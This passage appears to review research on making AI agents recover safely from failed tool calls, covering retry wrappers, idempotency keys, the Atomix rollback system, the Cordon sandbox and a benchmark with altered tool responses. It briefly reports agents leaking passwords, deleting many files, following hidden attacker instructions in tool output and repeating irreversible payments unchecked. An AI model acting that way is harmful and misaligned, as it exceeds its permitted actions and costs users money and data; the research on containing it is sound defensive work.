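The researchers tested this with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on two simulated tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out, and the other faults each had a 10–25% chance of occurring. Each row of the table covers 25 runs with the wrapper and 25 with blind retries.

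| Task | Faults | Success, blind retry | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

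The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the blind-retry agent was prompted to retry without checking. The table therefore compares two policies and doesn't show what the model would have done without that instruction. The success measure is also lenient. With high faults, all the wrapped runs on the customer task counted as successes even though 20% of them had duplicates.

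Most of the benefit came from the check. In a separate test on the customer task, blind retries succeeded in about 58% of runs and the full wrapper in 72%. A version that checked but never retried succeeded in 80% and had fewer duplicates than the full wrapper (20% versus 28%). The difference between the check-only version and the full wrapper could easily be chance, but retrying evidently added little.

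The wrapper fails when the check reads old data. If a payment has gone through but the list of payments is a minute behind, the check won't find it and the wrapper will pay again. An idempotency key would prevent the second payment, but only if the service supports them. The check is also impossible when a system can't be queried, as with most messages after they are sent.

Li rebuilt the checking part of this wrapper and tried it on four newer models. The share of runs that did everything exactly once changed by −1 to +3 percentage points, presumably because the stronger models already checked. A more elaborate version, which included a message that it would check before any repeat, made GPT-6 Sol perform worse. The model asked the human operator less often, and its duplicates on slow requests rose from 50% to 71%.

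#### Making a repeat harmless

Keys helped far more. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted one, agents used them in 98% of runs and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For slow requests it fell from 61% to 9%. The agent no longer has to know whether the first request worked, because sending it again is safe in either case. (Some actions are idempotent, or safe to repeat, without a key. Setting a customer's status to "active" twice is the same as setting it once.)

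An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the agent reuses it when retrying. In Li's runs, none of the 432 repeats with the original key caused a duplicate. In two runs the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries caused duplicates. New keys were a much bigger problem in a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, where GPT-OSS 20B had to rewrite whole blocks of code. The model gave the same operation a new key each time, and enforcing the keys did not detectably reduce harm over 17 cases.

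Software could instead derive the key from the content of the call, so that two identical calls get the same key. This would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 of the confirmed cases, it would also have matched calls that the task needed, for example when an agent emptied a cart and then had to add the same product again. It would not have fully prevented any of the six recoveries with a wrong new change, because the new change had no earlier call to match.

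Automatic retries by the software underneath the agent are the worst option when there are no idempotency keys. In Li's tests, they cut the share of runs that performed the action exactly once from 72% to 50%, because they repeated the action before any sign of a problem reached the model.

### Holding back what can't be undone

A check shows what one call did, but an agent may also need to reverse several successful steps because a later one failed. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this that sorts actions into three main groups. The agent can delay some actions, such as writing a local file. Others can happen right away because an opposite action can reverse them, which is known as compensation. For example, the agent can cancel a hotel booking, perhaps for a fee. The rest, such as sending an email, are irreversible.

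Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation.

1. Atomix makes the three bookings at once and records how to cancel each.
2. It holds the email back and returns a message to the agent that the email is in the queue.
3. When the agent has finished, the software that runs it seals the group of actions, so that nothing more can join.
4. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same bookings remains, and checks that nothing the agent read has changed since.
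5. If all is well, Atomix commits. The email goes out and the bookings become final.
6. If something failed, Atomix discards the email and cancels the bookings in reverse order.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on customer-service tasks for an online shop, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and a 30% chance of a fault at each call. With Atomix, the agent finished 57% of 30 tasks cleanly, without leftovers or duplicates. With six of the seven alternatives, it finished 0–7% cleanly. With the seventh, which restores a saved state of the workflow and replays it, the rate was 53%, statistically tied with Atomix. Without faults, the agent finished 6 of 10 tasks, so the faults made little difference when it used Atomix.

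Emails illustrate the advantage over replaying. In 500 runs, some other part of the task failed or changed, so an email should never have gone out, but the agent tried to send it.

| Method | Wrong emails sent (of 500) |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Restore and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, email wrongly labelled | 300 |

Two other methods also sent no emails that should have been held back, but they needed more custom code for each tool. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't get its result by blocking everything.

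The last row shows how much depends on the labels. A developer has to decide in advance which group each tool belongs to, and Atomix can't detect a mistake. It also can't ensure that two irreversible actions either both succeed or both fail. If a task ends by sending two emails and the second fails permanently, the first has already been sent, and Atomix can only record what happened. Cancelling a booking doesn't undo all its effects either, because the hotel has still seen it and may have turned away another guest in the meantime.

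*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls outside actions more strictly. It makes file changes in a separate copy of the agent's workspace and queues every outside action, even those that could be cancelled later. It reviews the whole task before releasing anything. In 45 test workflows with a risky action, such as leaking a password or deleting many files, Cordon stopped all 45, while methods based on existing defenses stopped 14. These tests mostly cover dangerous behavior and provide little evidence about missed failures, so the rollback tests are more relevant here. Cordon undid a bad step in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could carry on correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git, a common version-control tool, worked in none of the 15, or in 12 with a more thorough cleanup.

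If Cordon itself crashes while a command is running, it can't determine how far the command got and leaves the case to a person.

### When tools stop following the happy path

Rollback starts only after a person or system notices a failure. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) could measure how well agents notice failures. It has 398 happy-path scenarios and 182 variants in which some of the tools' responses were altered. The alterations introduce errors, missing data, several matches where the agent expects one, huge amounts of text, or hidden instructions from an attacker.

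In one scenario, a customer asks for all orders from the past 30 days. In the happy-path version, the tool returns five orders. In the altered version, it returns three, leaves out a tracking number, and still gives the total as five. The agent should report the three orders and point out that two are missing. When a tool returns an error, the agent should skip the steps that depend on it, but an agent that expects success would run them anyway.

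Naik and colleagues report no separate scores for the two kinds of scenario. The best of six models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 74.8% overall. In one setup it failed 151 of the 580 scenarios. Its success rate on altered scenarios in that setup could be anywhere from 17%, if all of those failures were in altered scenarios, to 100%, if none were. So although the benchmark includes both kinds of scenario, its published results can't show whether agents do worse off the happy path.

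Claude Opus 4.5 most often failed by leaving out a necessary call (46–48% of its failures), for example by creating a calendar event without checking for conflicts. Naik and colleagues also added checks that examine each call before it runs. These fixed 30 of the 151 failures and broke 2 of the 429 successes. But they don't examine what the call returns, so they wouldn't detect that a tool had returned three orders out of five.

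### Which actions still depend on prediction

A simple calculation shows how much a check can replace a good prediction. Let p be the probability that a payment went through, D the cost of paying twice and M the cost of not paying. Retrying costs p·D on average and continuing costs (1 − p)·M, so retrying is better when

p < M / (D + M)

If a duplicate action costs €100 (D) and a missed one costs €300 (M), the agent should retry whenever p, the probability that the first attempt succeeded, is below 75%. Near that threshold, it needs a fairly accurate estimate of p to choose well. If a reliable check is available for €2, checking is the cheapest option for any p between 2% and about 99%, so the agent hardly needs to estimate p. With an idempotency key, the agent can retry safely without checking.

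Checking helps less when requests are slow. If the check misses half of the payments that will go through, and the agent pays again after every empty result, then at p = 75% checking costs 2 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 100 = €39.50 on average. That is still less than the €75 for retrying or continuing without a check, but the agent's estimate of p matters again.

Rollback can replace prediction only if something detects the failure in time. The database backup in the previous section returned exit code 0 with 60 tables missing, and a system that rolls back only after an error would have committed the deletion. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this weakness in Atomix, which committed all 22 invalid changes that caused no error. After a developer added a rule against those changes, it committed none of them. Someone still has to predict what could go wrong, but a developer can do it once, in advance, while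 the agent would have to do it at every step.

Another drawback of holding an action back is that the agent has to rely on a prediction instead of a result. For example, it gets a message that its email is in the queue and has to carry on as though the email will arrive. Some actions can't be held back at all. An agent negotiating a price can't learn the other side's answer without sending the offer, as Trofimov and Novikov point out.

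Accurate prediction therefore matters most for actions that nobody can reverse, repeat safely or hold back until the rest of the task is done. Examples are sending an offer, making a payment to a service without keys, and deleting the only copy of some data, unless the agent can first work on a copy, as Cordon does with files. Agents don't seem to take extra care with such actions. In Li's tests, they repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of cases and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance but doesn't suggest more caution.
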